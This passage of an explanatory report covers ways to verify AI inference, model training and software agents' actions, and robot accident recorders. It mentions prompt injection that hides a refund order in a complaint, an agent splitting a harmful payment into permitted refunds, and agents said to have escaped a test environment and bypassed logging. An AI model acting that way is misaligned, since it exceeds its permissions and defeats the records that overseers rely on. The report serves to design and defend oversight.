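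Chan and colleagues also tested a rival method in which a second model grades the answers instead of checking how the provider produced them. They trained a model with 8 billion weights to get high grades from the grading model. Over 1,000 requests it scored 0.89, close to the 0.91 of a model with 70 billion weights, but human evaluators gave the smaller model 0.52 and the larger one 0.88. This is a good argument for checking the computation itself, but it doesn't test their own system.

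### Tying outputs to weights at Anthropic

Anthropic wants to know whether its own systems are running the right model. In April 2026, it set a September 30 deadline for the prototype mentioned earlier, which would tie outputs to a set of weights, a technique that Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) calls "provable inference." The company was concerned that sophisticated attackers might one day break in and modify a model after training to sabotage its work or make the model serve their own goals.

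On October 19, Anthropic (2026) reported that the prototype was finished. It runs on the company's live systems and tests whether the expected weights produced the outputs. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch." A signature can show that nobody changed the tokens after a server sent them, but the server could also sign the output of the wrong model. The check against the weights is meant to catch this.

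The company now calls the work "inference verification" because it thinks there are several ways to achieve high assurance and the old name suggested too narrow an approach. The update doesn't specify whether the prototype uses secure hardware, re-execution or something else, or mention any signature that customers could check. For now, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of the result. They can inspect FlashProve, but its published results are for Llama 4 Maverick, not Claude.

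## Verifying how a model was trained

Hashes, proofs, repeat runs and attestations can tie a route to the March model, but they don't show how the company trained that model. Suppose the company tells the city that it trained the model only on images from its own robots, not on footage from residents' doorbell cameras. The city's hash of the finished weights contains no information about the training data, so someone has to examine the training itself to check the claim.

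### Why training is harder to check than inference

Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. In each step, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples (the forward pass) and calculates the loss, a number that measures the error. It then works backwards through the layers to find how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the backward pass). These rates of change make up the gradient g. In the simplest version, the new weights are

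θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t, and η, the learning rate, controls how far they move. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and η is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. Many training methods also keep running averages of earlier gradients, so a checker needs those as well as the weights.

Each matrix product in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass, so a training step takes about three times as much computation as running the model on the same batch. A run can have a million steps, and each starts from the weights the previous one produced, so one incorrect step affects every step after it.

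Thousands of GPUs may share the work and add up one another's partial results. Rounding differences between machines, already a problem in inference, carry over into every later step. Allen and colleagues add that training is often randomised, for example in the order of the examples, so a checker also has to know the random choices. Many developers also keep their data and methods secret and would not share them with someone trying to repeat the run.

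### Committing to the training data

A company can post the Merkle root of its training images on a blockchain before training starts, then later prove that a particular image was in the collection. Proving that an image was not in the collection is harder. A verifier would have to search the complete list of hashes, and the search would miss a copy with even one pixel changed, because its hash would be different. Even a complete list does not show that the company trained only on those images.

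*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger with an entry for each training step or chosen checkpoint. Each entry records the batch of documents, some test results and a commitment to the new weights. The paper states that these records do not prove that the steps were performed correctly. The ledger's root covers document identifiers, so a developer could swap the text behind an identifier unless the identifier is a hash of that text.

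*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims about the data, code, settings and hardware used to train a model. The claims are tied to the finished model's hash so that nobody can attach them to a different model, but the signer could still be lying. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), engineers submit their data and model to a platform that runs the training, records the hashes and signs the result. This is better evidence if someone other than the engineers' employer operates the platform.

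### Proof-of-learning and its refutation

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to check the computation itself. The developer saves the weights at intervals, along with the data and settings for each stretch of training, and a verifier repeats some of the updates. If U is the update rule and xᵢ the data, the verifier accepts an update when

d(θᵢ₊₁, U(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

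where d measures the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance ε allows for rounding differences, but it also gives a cheat room to work in.

Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed how to fake such a log with less computation than training takes, by constructing data that appears to lead from one saved set of weights to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presented further attacks. The survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the weaknesses as systemic and says that fixing them depends on a better understanding of how training works.

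The method is also poor evidence of which data a model was trained on. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) explains that different examples can produce almost identical updates. The robot company might train on doorbell footage and then log other images that pass the same check.

### A proposal for the largest training runs

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, combine commitments, cryptographic proofs and a device that the developer doesn't control:

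1. Before training, the developer posts H(H(a) ‖ R(D) ‖ R(W₀)) on a public ledger. Here a is a private specification of the model's architecture and training procedure, and R(D) and R(W₀) are the Merkle roots of the dataset and the initial weights.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The developer performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
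3. During the run, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and the developer publishes the roots in a hash chain.
4. A device belonging to the auditor copies and hashes the traffic between the machines.
5. Once part of the record is final, the auditor reveals a random number, committed to in advance, that selects which steps and values to check. The developer repeats those calculations from stored weights and proves that the results match both the published roots and the network traffic.

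The network device is necessary because the developer makes all the other records. Suppose a developer has promised not to train models above a certain size. It could train a forbidden model on its main cluster and publish roots for a smaller, permitted run, using a consistent set of numbers computed on a few machines elsewhere. Every proof would succeed, because a proof shows that numbers follow from one another but not which machines produced them. Peigné and colleagues call runs like this "phantom computations". With the device in place, the selected values must also match messages sent between the inspected machines. The device cannot detect a second cluster that the auditor doesn't know about.

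Unlike the integer-based systems described earlier, this design would prove the floating-point operations that the GPUs performed. To save work, it checks only 4,605 random entries of each matrix product. If 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about one in 10²⁰.

The proofs could also enforce a limit on computing power by keeping a running total of operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but regulators currently rely on developers to report the number. Random checks would easily find large violations. If a developer secretly trained on twice the declared data, half of the batches would contain examples missing from the dataset's root, and checking seven random batches would find at least one of these 99% of the time.

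### What the proposal would cost and what it leaves out

Peigné and colleagues estimate that their design would add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. Most of the increase comes from making the GPUs produce identical results every time. The researchers measured that part at 1.6–8.2%, but only on a model with 7 billion weights and eight GPUs, and they calculated the rest.

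The developer would also have to store recent weights to be able to repeat a step. One copy takes up 810 gigabytes, so 100 steps need 81 terabytes, which is modest for such a cluster. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost around $14,000. The researchers suggest ten of these proofs per run and thousands of smaller ones, for about $326,000 in total. They expect a working proof of concept to take about 36 months.

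Earlier estimates of the overhead were far higher, such as the figure of around 500,000 times that Peigné and colleagues cite from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Most of the improvement comes from checking less of the computation. Sampling the entries of each matrix product cuts the work per step by a factor of roughly 100,000, and the developer then proves only a small share of the steps.

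The design does not yet cover:

- mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network
- reinforcement learning after the main training, in which the model learns from its own scored outputs
- training spread over several data centres
- traffic between GPUs inside the same machine

Peigné and colleagues think they can add the missing features without starting again, but these are large omissions. FlashProve's developers used Llama 4 Maverick, which is a mixture-of-experts model, and reinforcement learning is increasingly important to what the best models can do.

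The paper also lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a whole language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which nobody had yet done, so the "is possible" in the title is a forecast. The researchers plan to start with a model of just a million weights, and they acknowledge that failure would mean redesigning the protocol. Hardware faults are another problem. A run of this size might have 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning, and a cheat could try to pass off deliberate changes as such errors.

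### What random checks can find

If a fraction f of the steps is false and an auditor checks n steps at random, the chance of finding at least one false step is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the steps are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, as in the earlier example with mislabelled images. If a run of a million steps contains only one false step, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. The auditor would have to check 950,000 steps to raise that chance to 95%.

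The robot company could cheat by falsifying a single step. At step 600,000, it could replace its weights with those of a model it had trained on doorbell footage, then continue honestly, and every other step would pass verification. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that their design would probably miss a single well-chosen false step. Proving every step would prevent this, but at $14,000 per step, proving 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the assumed training budget.

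As with checks on a sample of a model's layers, widespread cheating is much easier to catch than a single targeted change.

### Proofs that researchers have built

Existing proofs of training cover much smaller jobs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a system from 2024, takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. ZkAudit, also from 2024, comes closest to what the city wants. According to Allen and colleagues, the developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can then request other calculations on the weights and data, which might include a count of doorbell images. But proving each step takes 328 seconds for a network with only 3.5 million weights.

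VeriLoRA, also called *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), produces proofs of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It uses a method that freezes the original weights W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the adapted model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, B and A together might have only 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update to B and A.

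Proving one training step on a single example took 122 seconds for a 3-billion-weight model and 249 seconds for a 13-billion-weight one, on one A100 GPU. Commitments took another 156 and 554 seconds, respectively. Checking took less than four seconds. At these speeds, the proofs and commitments for 1,000 steps on the larger model would take more than nine days, even with only one example per step.

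To avoid this overhead, Liang and colleagues prove a model's test score instead of its training. In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score on those texts. The researchers estimate that proving takes 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. They added up these times from separate measurements of each type of operation on synthetic data. Although the name stands for "proof of training", the proof doesn't establish who trained the model or on what data, so a stolen model would also pass.

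### Repeating parts of the training

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses deposits and repeat runs to verify training when customers pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider saves the training state every 2,000 steps and posts a Merkle root of the saved states. A five-member committee then repeats 5% of the intervals between saves, selected using a random value that becomes available only after the root is posted, such as a block hash. The committee compares gradients and allows for the differences that honest runs showed on ten types of GPU.

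The check caught every shortcut tested, including skipping a tenth of a batch. Su and colleagues also designed an attack that stayed within the allowed differences, but it changed none of the targeted predictions. When they applied the distance check from proof-of-learning to a model with 4 billion weights, the same kind of attack succeeded 31% of the time with intervals of 400 steps and every time with intervals of 2,000.

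For a million-step run that trains 24.9 million of that model's weights, they calculate an overhead of 14.3%. This looks low, since five members each repeating 5% of the run would together do 25% as much work as the training. Saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces storage from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. The ledger transactions use about 800,000 gas, or $2.40 at the earlier illustrative prices.

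The run has 500 intervals and the committee repeats 25 of them, so a single false interval goes undetected 95% of the time. Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of about $493 for this job. By the earlier stake formula, deterring a provider who could gain $100,000 by tampering with one interval would require a deposit of $1.9 million. The method also requires an honest majority on the committee and gives the committee access to the training data, so many companies with secrets to protect could not use it.

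*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that checks training on the developer's own machines during the run. After each update, the software computes a compact summary of the weights and adds hashes of the summary and the data to a signed chain. A change to the weights can leave the summary the same only if it affects many weights at once. The software also repeats a random 1% of the updates, which gives it a 95% chance of catching a developer who cheated in 300 updates, but only a 1% chance if the developer cheated in one.

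Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, split between two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. They report that the system does best in set-ups like this one, where exchanging data between GPUs limits the speed. An auditor can search the record to check whether the developer used a particular piece of data, such as the doorbell footage. But the signatures come from a program on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the developer can't copy, change or imitate it. A developer who did so could sign a record of a run that never happened.

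## Records of what software agents were allowed to do and did

Training records, proofs and attestations concern how a system arrived at an answer. A software agent also acts on its answers by sending emails, changing databases or spending money. Suppose the delivery company lets an AI agent handle complaints and refund up to $50 per order without approval. A customer writes that the robot left her parcel in the rain, and the agent decides to refund $45. An auditor later wants to know whether the agent was allowed to issue the refund and whether it did.

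### The evidence one refund can leave

| Stage | Possible evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A signature from the agent's key | Someone copied the key |
| Authority | The company's signed permission to refund up to $50 per order | The company has since withdrawn it |
| Request | A signed request to refund $45 on order 1182 | The complaint was false |
| Policy decision | A signed approval that names the version of the rules | The rules are bad |
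| Tool call | A copy of the message to the payment provider | The message differs from the approved request |
| Outside response | The provider's signed reply, or a web-response proof of it | The provider accepts the refund but the transfer fails |
| Effect | The customer's bank statement | The money arrived, but nobody had approved it |

The company's own systems produce every record up to the tool call, so an auditor who distrusts the company also needs the provider's reply or the bank statement.

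It also helps if different companies' records use the same format. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for an agent's messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events. Transparency logs could accept records in this format directly.

### Why permission is not proof of payment

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, set out what an agent would have to prove to show that it may make a particular request. Their zero-knowledge proof refers to six public values:

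- the agent's identifier
- a hash of the request, including the tool, the order and the amount
- a hash of the context, such as the status of the order
- the version of the policy
- a number that the agent may use only once
- a time

The proof shows that the agent knows the secret key behind its identifier, that the private request and context match their hashes, and that the request and context together satisfy the policy. Without the hash of the request, the agent could get approval for $45 and attach the same proof to a refund of $450. The request also needs a standard format, because "45" and "45.00" have different hashes.

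A gateway, the program that controls access to the payment system, checks the proof and the time, and checks that the single-use number is not on a list of used ones. An attacker who controlled the gateway could accept the same proof twice and refund $90, but could not make the proof fit a different amount. A smart contract could keep the list instead, for roughly the price of anchoring a root.

Even a perfect proof of authorisation leaves the tool call open. If x stands for the public values and π for the proof, then

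Verify(x, π) = 1 does not imply q_exec = q_auth

where q_auth is the request the agent proved it could make and q_exec is the one its software carried out. The agent computes the proof before it acts, from a description of what it intends to do. If a bug then turns $45 into $450, or the program crashes and sends nothing, the proof is still valid. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández consider this gap an open problem. Closing it, they argue, takes evidence from the moment of execution, such as an attestation or a signed receipt.

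Their prototype covers the agent, a committed plan, the single-use number and the time, but not yet the context. It uses Groth16 on the curve bn128, another name for BN254, so the Ethereum Foundation's warning about that curve applies here too.

### Making every payment pass through one gateway

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, try to close the gap by dividing the work among components that cannot do one another's jobs. Despite the title, their evidence consists of signed, hash-chained records and not a cryptographic proof of a computation. The refund would take four steps:

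1. The planner, here the AI agent, proposes the refund under a contract. This is a document that fixes what the agent may do and until when, not a smart contract.
2. The gateway compares the proposal with the contract and signs an approval or a refusal.
3. The effector, the only component with the credentials for the payment account, reports the planned payment to a recorder, which signs the entry and adds it to the chain.
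4. The effector sends the payment once the recorder has confirmed the entry.

A validator can later check that the contract was in force, that an approval covered each action, that nothing happened after a refusal, and that the chain is intact. It also compares the recorded inputs with their hashes, so someone can replay the run.

The design works only if every payment goes through the effector. If an engineer left a copy of the credentials in an old script, an agent that found it could make refunds that never entered the record, and the remaining entries would still pass. Rhodes and Kang include this in their security bound. In simplified form, the probability that the validator accepts a false history is at most

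δ + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

where δ covers forged signatures and hash collisions, and the other terms cover unrecorded effects, undeclared inputs and clock errors. Cryptography can make δ negligible but has no influence on the rest. If one run in 1,000 had an unrecorded effect, the bound could not fall below 0.1%, however strong the signatures were.

The recorder writes its entry before the payment, so every payment has an entry. But if the effector crashes between steps 3 and 4, the log contains an entry for a refund that the customer never received. To rule this out, the company has to log the provider's reply as a separate event.

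In tests on one machine, the prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds. This raised the time for a single action by 66%, from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, but the time for a batch of 50 by only 4.4%. Either delay is much shorter than the seconds a language model may take to write a reply. A record of eight events was about 1.1 KB after compression, though the inputs needed for a replay could add ten to a hundred times as much.

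The validator rejected every forged history in 10,000 tampering trials and 10,000 gateway-bypass trials. The bypass trials were of limited value because each one left an entry without an approval, whereas a payment made with leaked credentials would leave no entry to reject.

The gateway limits the damage from prompt injection, which is the use of misleading instructions in text that an agent reads. If a complaint included a hidden order to refund $5,000, the gateway would block the refund even if the agent tried to issue it. But the same trick could cause the agent to pay $45 to everyone who asks. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that if a contract permits harmful actions, the record of those actions will be valid.

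### Adding a signature from the chip

The gateway and recorder run on the company's own machines, so the company could replace either one. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) compares such a record to a logbook kept by the crew. It proposes pairing the record with a chip's attestation, which it likens to a sealed flight recorder. This signed statement would include a hash of the recorded outcome.

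The auditor then reaches two verdicts, one on the record (authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate) and one on the platform (attested, contested or expired). An authorised record can come from a contested platform. In the refund example, this would happen if the log showed a permitted payment of $45 but the chip's measurement did not match the model the company said it was using.

Sokolov tested four cases. A correct measurement was classed as attested, a changed model measurement as contested and an old statement as expired, and the check rejected an outcome altered afterwards. However, the chip was emulated in software, the "model" was a stand-in hash, and the record was authorised every time. The experiment shows that the components work together, but not that real hardware would resist an attack. If the approved software wrongly recorded a refund as sent, the record would still be classed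 as authorised and attested.

A similar idea is TRACE, a specification for hardware-attested records of AI agents that the Linux Foundation took on in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, the security company OPAQUE developed it with support from the chipmakers AMD and Intel, as well as Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute.

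### Requiring evidence from outside the company

A correctly recorded refund may still rest on a false complaint. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, borrows a remedy from medicine. Nobody inspects a doctor's reasoning before a patient gets a controlled drug, but the prescription requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate source. An AI agent would likewise be free to plan as it liked but would need outside evidence for high-risk actions:

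1. The agent declares that it wants to refund $45 on order 1182. A governance hub issues a random identifier for this request and lists the evidence it requires.
2. The agent collects signed statements that contain the identifier and an expiry time. The payment provider might confirm that the customer paid $60 and has had no refund, and a weather service that it rained on Mill Street.
3. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule to the facts.
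4. If the rule allows the refund, the hub makes the payment itself or gives the agent a token that is valid only for this action. It logs the decision with the evidence.

The agent cannot forge the statements because it doesn't have the sources' keys, and the identifier stops it from reusing old ones. If the hub makes the payment, the agent also cannot change the amount after approval.

The hub can verify only who signed a statement. The weather service may be right that it rained even though the parcel was sheltered under a porch. A fact can also change between the check and the payment, so the expiry time has to be short. Collecting several statements takes time and money, so the method suits Salfeld-Nebgen's own examples, prescribing drugs and releasing software, better than a $45 refund.

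Salfeld-Nebgen also concedes that an agent can break a harmful goal into permitted steps. For example, it could send $500 to an accomplice by refunding $50 on each of ten orders. A daily limit per customer would help only if the hub updates the running total as part of each approval. With a $50 limit, two requests for $45 could arrive together. If the hub compares both with a total of $0 before recording either, it approves both and pays out $90. A smart contract avoids this error if it checks and updates the total in a single transaction, because the blockchain executes transactions in a fixed order.

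### Proving the whole transcript

None of these records proves that the promised model chose to make the refund. If another company provides the agent, that company could substitute a cheaper model or invent a tool's reply, such as "customer has paid $600", to steer the model's next decision. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with one cryptographic proof over the agent's transcript, which contains the model's text and its tools' replies.

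Like DeepProve, zkAgent proves the finished text in a single run. The proof covers every stage from converting tokens into numbers to choosing the next token. Each tool reply comes with a smaller proof, either that a particular website sent it or that a particular program produced it.

For a real coding-assistant run, proving took 99.74 seconds and verification took 0.28 seconds. For GPT-2 and a 512-token transcript, proving took 0.40 seconds per token, or about 205 seconds in total. Wang and colleagues calculate this to be 767 times as fast as zkGPT. Most of the speedup probably comes from not repeating the work for every token, since DeepProve, which also avoids this, takes about a third of a second per token for the same model.

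An auditor checking one disputed refund can reasonably wait 100 seconds, but that wait would be a nuisance before every payment. The proof also does not show that the agent was allowed to make the refund. If the model had decided to refund $450, a proof of that transcript would be just as valid. A transcript of one session also does not show refunds that the agent made in other sessions.

| Design | What it can show about the refund | What it depends on | What it can miss |
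|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of Execution | An approval came before the payment | Only the effector can pay | Payments with leaked credentials |
| Attested action evidence | The approved software wrote the record | The chip and a complete measurement | A false entry by approved software |
| Institutional attestations | Outside sources confirmed the required facts | Honest, independent sources | A harmful series of permitted refunds |
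| zkAgent | The committed model wrote the request after these tool replies | The proof software and the evidence for each reply | Missing permission; other sessions |

*VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes a framework in which each agent has an identity document that describes its configuration and specifies which kind of evidence a verifier should demand. The framework accepts secure hardware, cryptographic proofs and web-response proofs, so an agent that calls a model over the internet can use different methods for different parts of its work.

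### ERC-8004, a public register of agents

A customer who deals with an unfamiliar agent first has to find its key and some reason to trust it. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard titled "Trustless Agents", offers a shared register for this. According to Blockworks Research's *ERC 8004*, its authors come from the cryptocurrency companies MetaMask and Coinbase, the Ethereum Foundation and Google. They introduced it in August 2025, and their announcement of *ERC-8004* describes three registries on the blockchain, with everything specific to an application left off-chain:

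- The identity registry gives each agent a unique token linked to a file with its name, description and the internet addresses of its services.
- The reputation registry stores feedback from clients.
- The validation registry stores requests to check an agent's work and the checkers' responses.

The specification was still a draft when CryptoSlate reported on it, but the contracts have been live on Ethereum's main network since January 29, 2026. A software library, Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.3.0*, lists deployments on 16 main networks and 14 test networks. RNWY's *ERC-8004* reports more than 24,000 agent registrations in the first week. RNWY sells its own identity product for these agents. The figure includes registered agents whether or not they do any work, and one person with a script could register thousands.

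An entry for the refund agent would show that whoever controlled a certain key had registered these details by a certain time, but not which company controlled the key, which model the agent used, or whether the agent was allowed to refund $45. The operator may also change, because the token is transferable, according to the Monad blockchain's documentation. A buyer could replace the model of an agent with a good reputation, and the old feedback would stay attached to the token. However, a guide to *ERC-8004* says the standard clears the agent's payment address after a sale so that new income doesn't go to the previous owner.

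Ratings are equally easy to misread. The registry stores individual scores, and readers must decide which raters to trust. The company could open a hundred accounts and use them to give its own agent high ratings.

Validation entries can be stronger evidence, depending on how the checker worked. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer offered to supply results from AgentChain, a system with deposits and a dispute search like the one described earlier. Each round of AgentChain's search narrows the dispute to an eighth of the remaining steps instead of half, so 4 billion steps take 11 rounds instead of 32. An entry based on AgentChain's results would be good evidence that a computation was correct, but it wouldn't show whether a customer received her money.

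Another participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion objected that the standard is "fundamentally a registry for service endpoints" and that its title overstates what it does. That description fits the identity registry. A common directory is still useful, but it doesn't need a blockchain. The Agent Name Service, which joined the Linux Foundation in November 2026, lets agents prove their identity much as a website does with its domain name and certificate (Rudra, 2026, *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*). In the case of the refund agent, the customer would probably learn more from a link to the company's own domain than from a token number.

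### The "proof of control" standard

The Advanced AI Society released version 0.1 of its standard on September 23, 2026. LF Decentralized Trust's launch announcement, *Who's Watching the Machines?* (2026), describes the standard's aim as tamper-evident evidence that an agent stayed within the controls it was given. The mechanism has to generate this evidence while the agent acts and tie it to a known operator. Anyone should be able to check the evidence without special access or reliance on the operator's word. The standard covers provenance, privacy, portability, authorisation, identity and security.

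For the refund, this would mean evidence showing who operated the agent, what its limit was and that the payment was within it. Publishing the full record would expose the customer's purchases, which conflicts with the standard's privacy goals. The company could instead publish commitments and a zero-knowledge proof that the amount was under the limit, like the proof for the trading cap described earlier.

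The announcement doesn't mention a ledger, though the society's leader, Tricia Wang, favours distributed ledgers. A distributed ledger could hold the roots of agents' logs and a list of operators' keys, but so could a witnessed transparency log. The stated requirements therefore do not seem to depend on a blockchain.

The standard is housed in a community lab within LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation's branch for decentralised technology, which is also a weaker endorsement than the foundation's name might suggest. The society had joined LF Decentralized Trust as an associate member in April, according to the Linux Foundation's *LF Decentralized Trust Announces 10 New Members* (2026).

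A more basic objection is that a record can reveal a breach without preventing it. Roberts presents proof of control as a way to limit agents such as those from OpenAI that escaped their test environment and raided other companies' sites. But an escaped agent can use stolen credentials and bypass the software meant to record its actions. Evidence can stop such an agent only where the other party demands it before acting, for example if a payment provider refuses every refund request without a valid authorisation. Elsewhere, the auditor learns of the damage afterwards. Although the provider may be able to reverse a wrong refund, some damage, such as the leak of a customer database, cannot be undone.

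Recording an order to stop has the same limitation. If the company withdraws the agent's permission at 14:05 and logs the withdrawal, a gateway still using an old copy of the permissions can approve another refund at 14:06. The IETF's *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), a draft specification for instructions that pass through several systems before they take effect, requires the records to preserve any uncertainty about whether an instruction arrived and what it did.

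## Recording a robot's actions and checking that its task was done

When a robot leaves a parcel on a doorstep, the only record may be the robot's own, in which case an investigator depends on what its designers chose to store. A refund issued by a software agent, by contrast, is also recorded by the payment provider.

### A flight recorder for robots

Larger aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern ones record more than 1,000 quantities. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford proposed an equivalent for robots. They called it an ethical black box because they thought it would be unethical not to have one. A draft standard followed from Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. It has fields for:

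- sensor inputs, such as touch, distance, acceleration, sound clips and camera images
- motor commands, together with the positions the motors actually reached
- decisions, each with a numeric code and, ideally, a reason ("obstacle detected")
- commands from people and the robot's replies
- battery level and wireless connection

Recording both the command and the actual position helps locate a fault. If the delivery robot hit a cyclist and the log shows a command to stop while the wheels kept turning, the brakes probably failed. If there was no such command, the investigator should look at the sensors and the software.

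The draft standard suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten. A delivery robot at 6 km/h covers 3.3 metres between motor records and 17 metres between images, so a collision could begin and end without appearing in either. It allows faster recording, but it makes every sensor, motor and decision field optional, so a recorder that left them all out would still comply.

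Each record ends with a checksum, a short number computed from its contents. The draft's checksum is non-cryptographic, so it detects accidental damage but not tampering, because anyone who edits a record can easily make the checksum match. To make tampering detectable, the robot company would have to add signatures and a hash chain and store the hashes with someone else. The company would also have to copy the data promptly after an accident, because the recorder overwrites its oldest records when its memory is full. Aircraft recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data, but some car recorders hold only 30 seconds.

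Even a complete set of records may not contain the event that matters. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional case in which an elderly woman falls at home and her care robot does not raise the alarm. The recorder contains no trace of the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, that its sensors were producing bad data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. The cleaner wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, which probably caused the bad data. A blockchain would not have helped the investigators, because nobody had deleted the fall from the record.

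Winfield and colleagues stress that accident investigators try to prevent future accidents. In aviation, the law may bar others from using investigators' evidence to punish people or pursue claims. But insurers and manufacturers want to determine who should pay, which gives whoever holds the log a reason to change it.

### RobotChain and the factory with several robot makers

Suppose a factory uses robot arms from two manufacturers and one arm drops a part onto the other. The factory keeps the logs, so neither manufacturer can be sure the logs are complete. According to Lopes and Alexandre (2019), investigators may discard ordinary machine logs because people can alter them.

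*Robotchain* (Fernandes and Alexandre, 2019) proposed that the factory and the manufacturers share a blockchain. The manufacturers would get data that the factory's employees had not filtered, and the factory would keep its production data away from outsiders. A small computer attached to each robot would translate its events into a common format, so the robot would need no extra software.

In a later demonstration, a robot arm moved ping-pong balls along a track. In *Controlling Robots using Artificial Intelligence and a Consortium Blockchain*, Lopes, Alexandre and Pereira (2019) recorded the arm's position, speed and effort on the ledger. They kept the camera images in an ordinary database and put only each image's hash and identifier on the ledger. A trusted program counted the balls in each image and sent the number to a smart contract, which set the arm's speed. Each movement took 6/x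 seconds when there were x balls to move, so the arm moved faster when there were more balls. It stopped when there were none.

The arm's speed depended on an accurate count, so the manufacturers would have to agree on both the ledger and who runs the counting program.

The robots' small computers also lacked the storage for a ledger that grew forever. *A Time-Segmented Consortium Blockchain for Robotic Event Registration* (Fernandes and Alexandre, 2019) describes a chain split into segments to solve this. After a fixed number of blocks, the network starts a new segment, whose first block contains the hash of the old segment's last block. The second block copies over the smart contracts. The robots' computers keep only the newest segment, while a few larger machines, called cold storage nodes, keep all of them.

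In tests, a segment of ten blocks took up about 2.3 MB. At that rate, a computer that kept every block would need about 230 MB after 1,000 blocks, while one that kept only the newest segment would still need about 2.3 MB. The linked hashes cannot restore a deleted segment, so each manufacturer should run its own cold storage node. If the factory ran them all, it could lose the records from the week of the accident.

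### Why the recording stays off the ledger

Robots produce far more data than these tests did. A colour camera with 1280 by 720 pixels uses three bytes per pixel, so at 30 frames a second an uncompressed recording grows by

1280 × 720 × 3 × 30 = 82,944,000 bytes per second

or about 83 MB. That adds up to 2.4 terabytes in an eight-hour day from one camera. In the 12 seconds between Ethereum blocks, the camera produces almost 1 GB, while a whole block has room for about 1.5 MB. Even if compression shrank the video a hundredfold, one robot would need more than six times the network's entire capacity.

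The company can instead store the video in one-minute files and anchor their Merkle root, as it does with its log. It has to hash the versions it will keep, because recompressing a video changes its hash. Someone also has to keep the video, because the root alone can't show what happened.

### Why a blockchain cannot steer a robot

Robot arm controllers commonly adjust the motors hundreds of times a second. Fernandes and Alexandre measured about one second per transaction for RobotChain with five simulated computers. All five ran on one machine, so the figure doesn't include network delay. With ten simulated computers, some transactions took longer than the 15-second limit. Fernandes and Alexandre concluded that the system had to become at least 100 times faster.

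Fernandes and Alexandre propose using RobotChain in a system where cameras monitor the area around a robot and a smart contract slows or stops the robot when a person comes too close. Transaction time matters here because, at one second per transaction, someone walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second would be 1.4 metres closer before the contract received the warning.

Public blockchains are slower still. The delivery robot travels 20 metres between two Ethereum blocks and 1.5 kilometres in the quarter of an hour a block normally takes to become final. If it had to wait for a transaction before braking, it could not stop in time to avoid the cyclist.

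The robot itself therefore has to control braking and steering. *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* (Ando, 2026) similarly argues that systems using large AI models should separate fast decisions from slow ones and keep authority over safety distinct. A ledger can handle decisions that can wait, such as assigning a job or releasing a payment.

### RODEO: paying a robot for proven work

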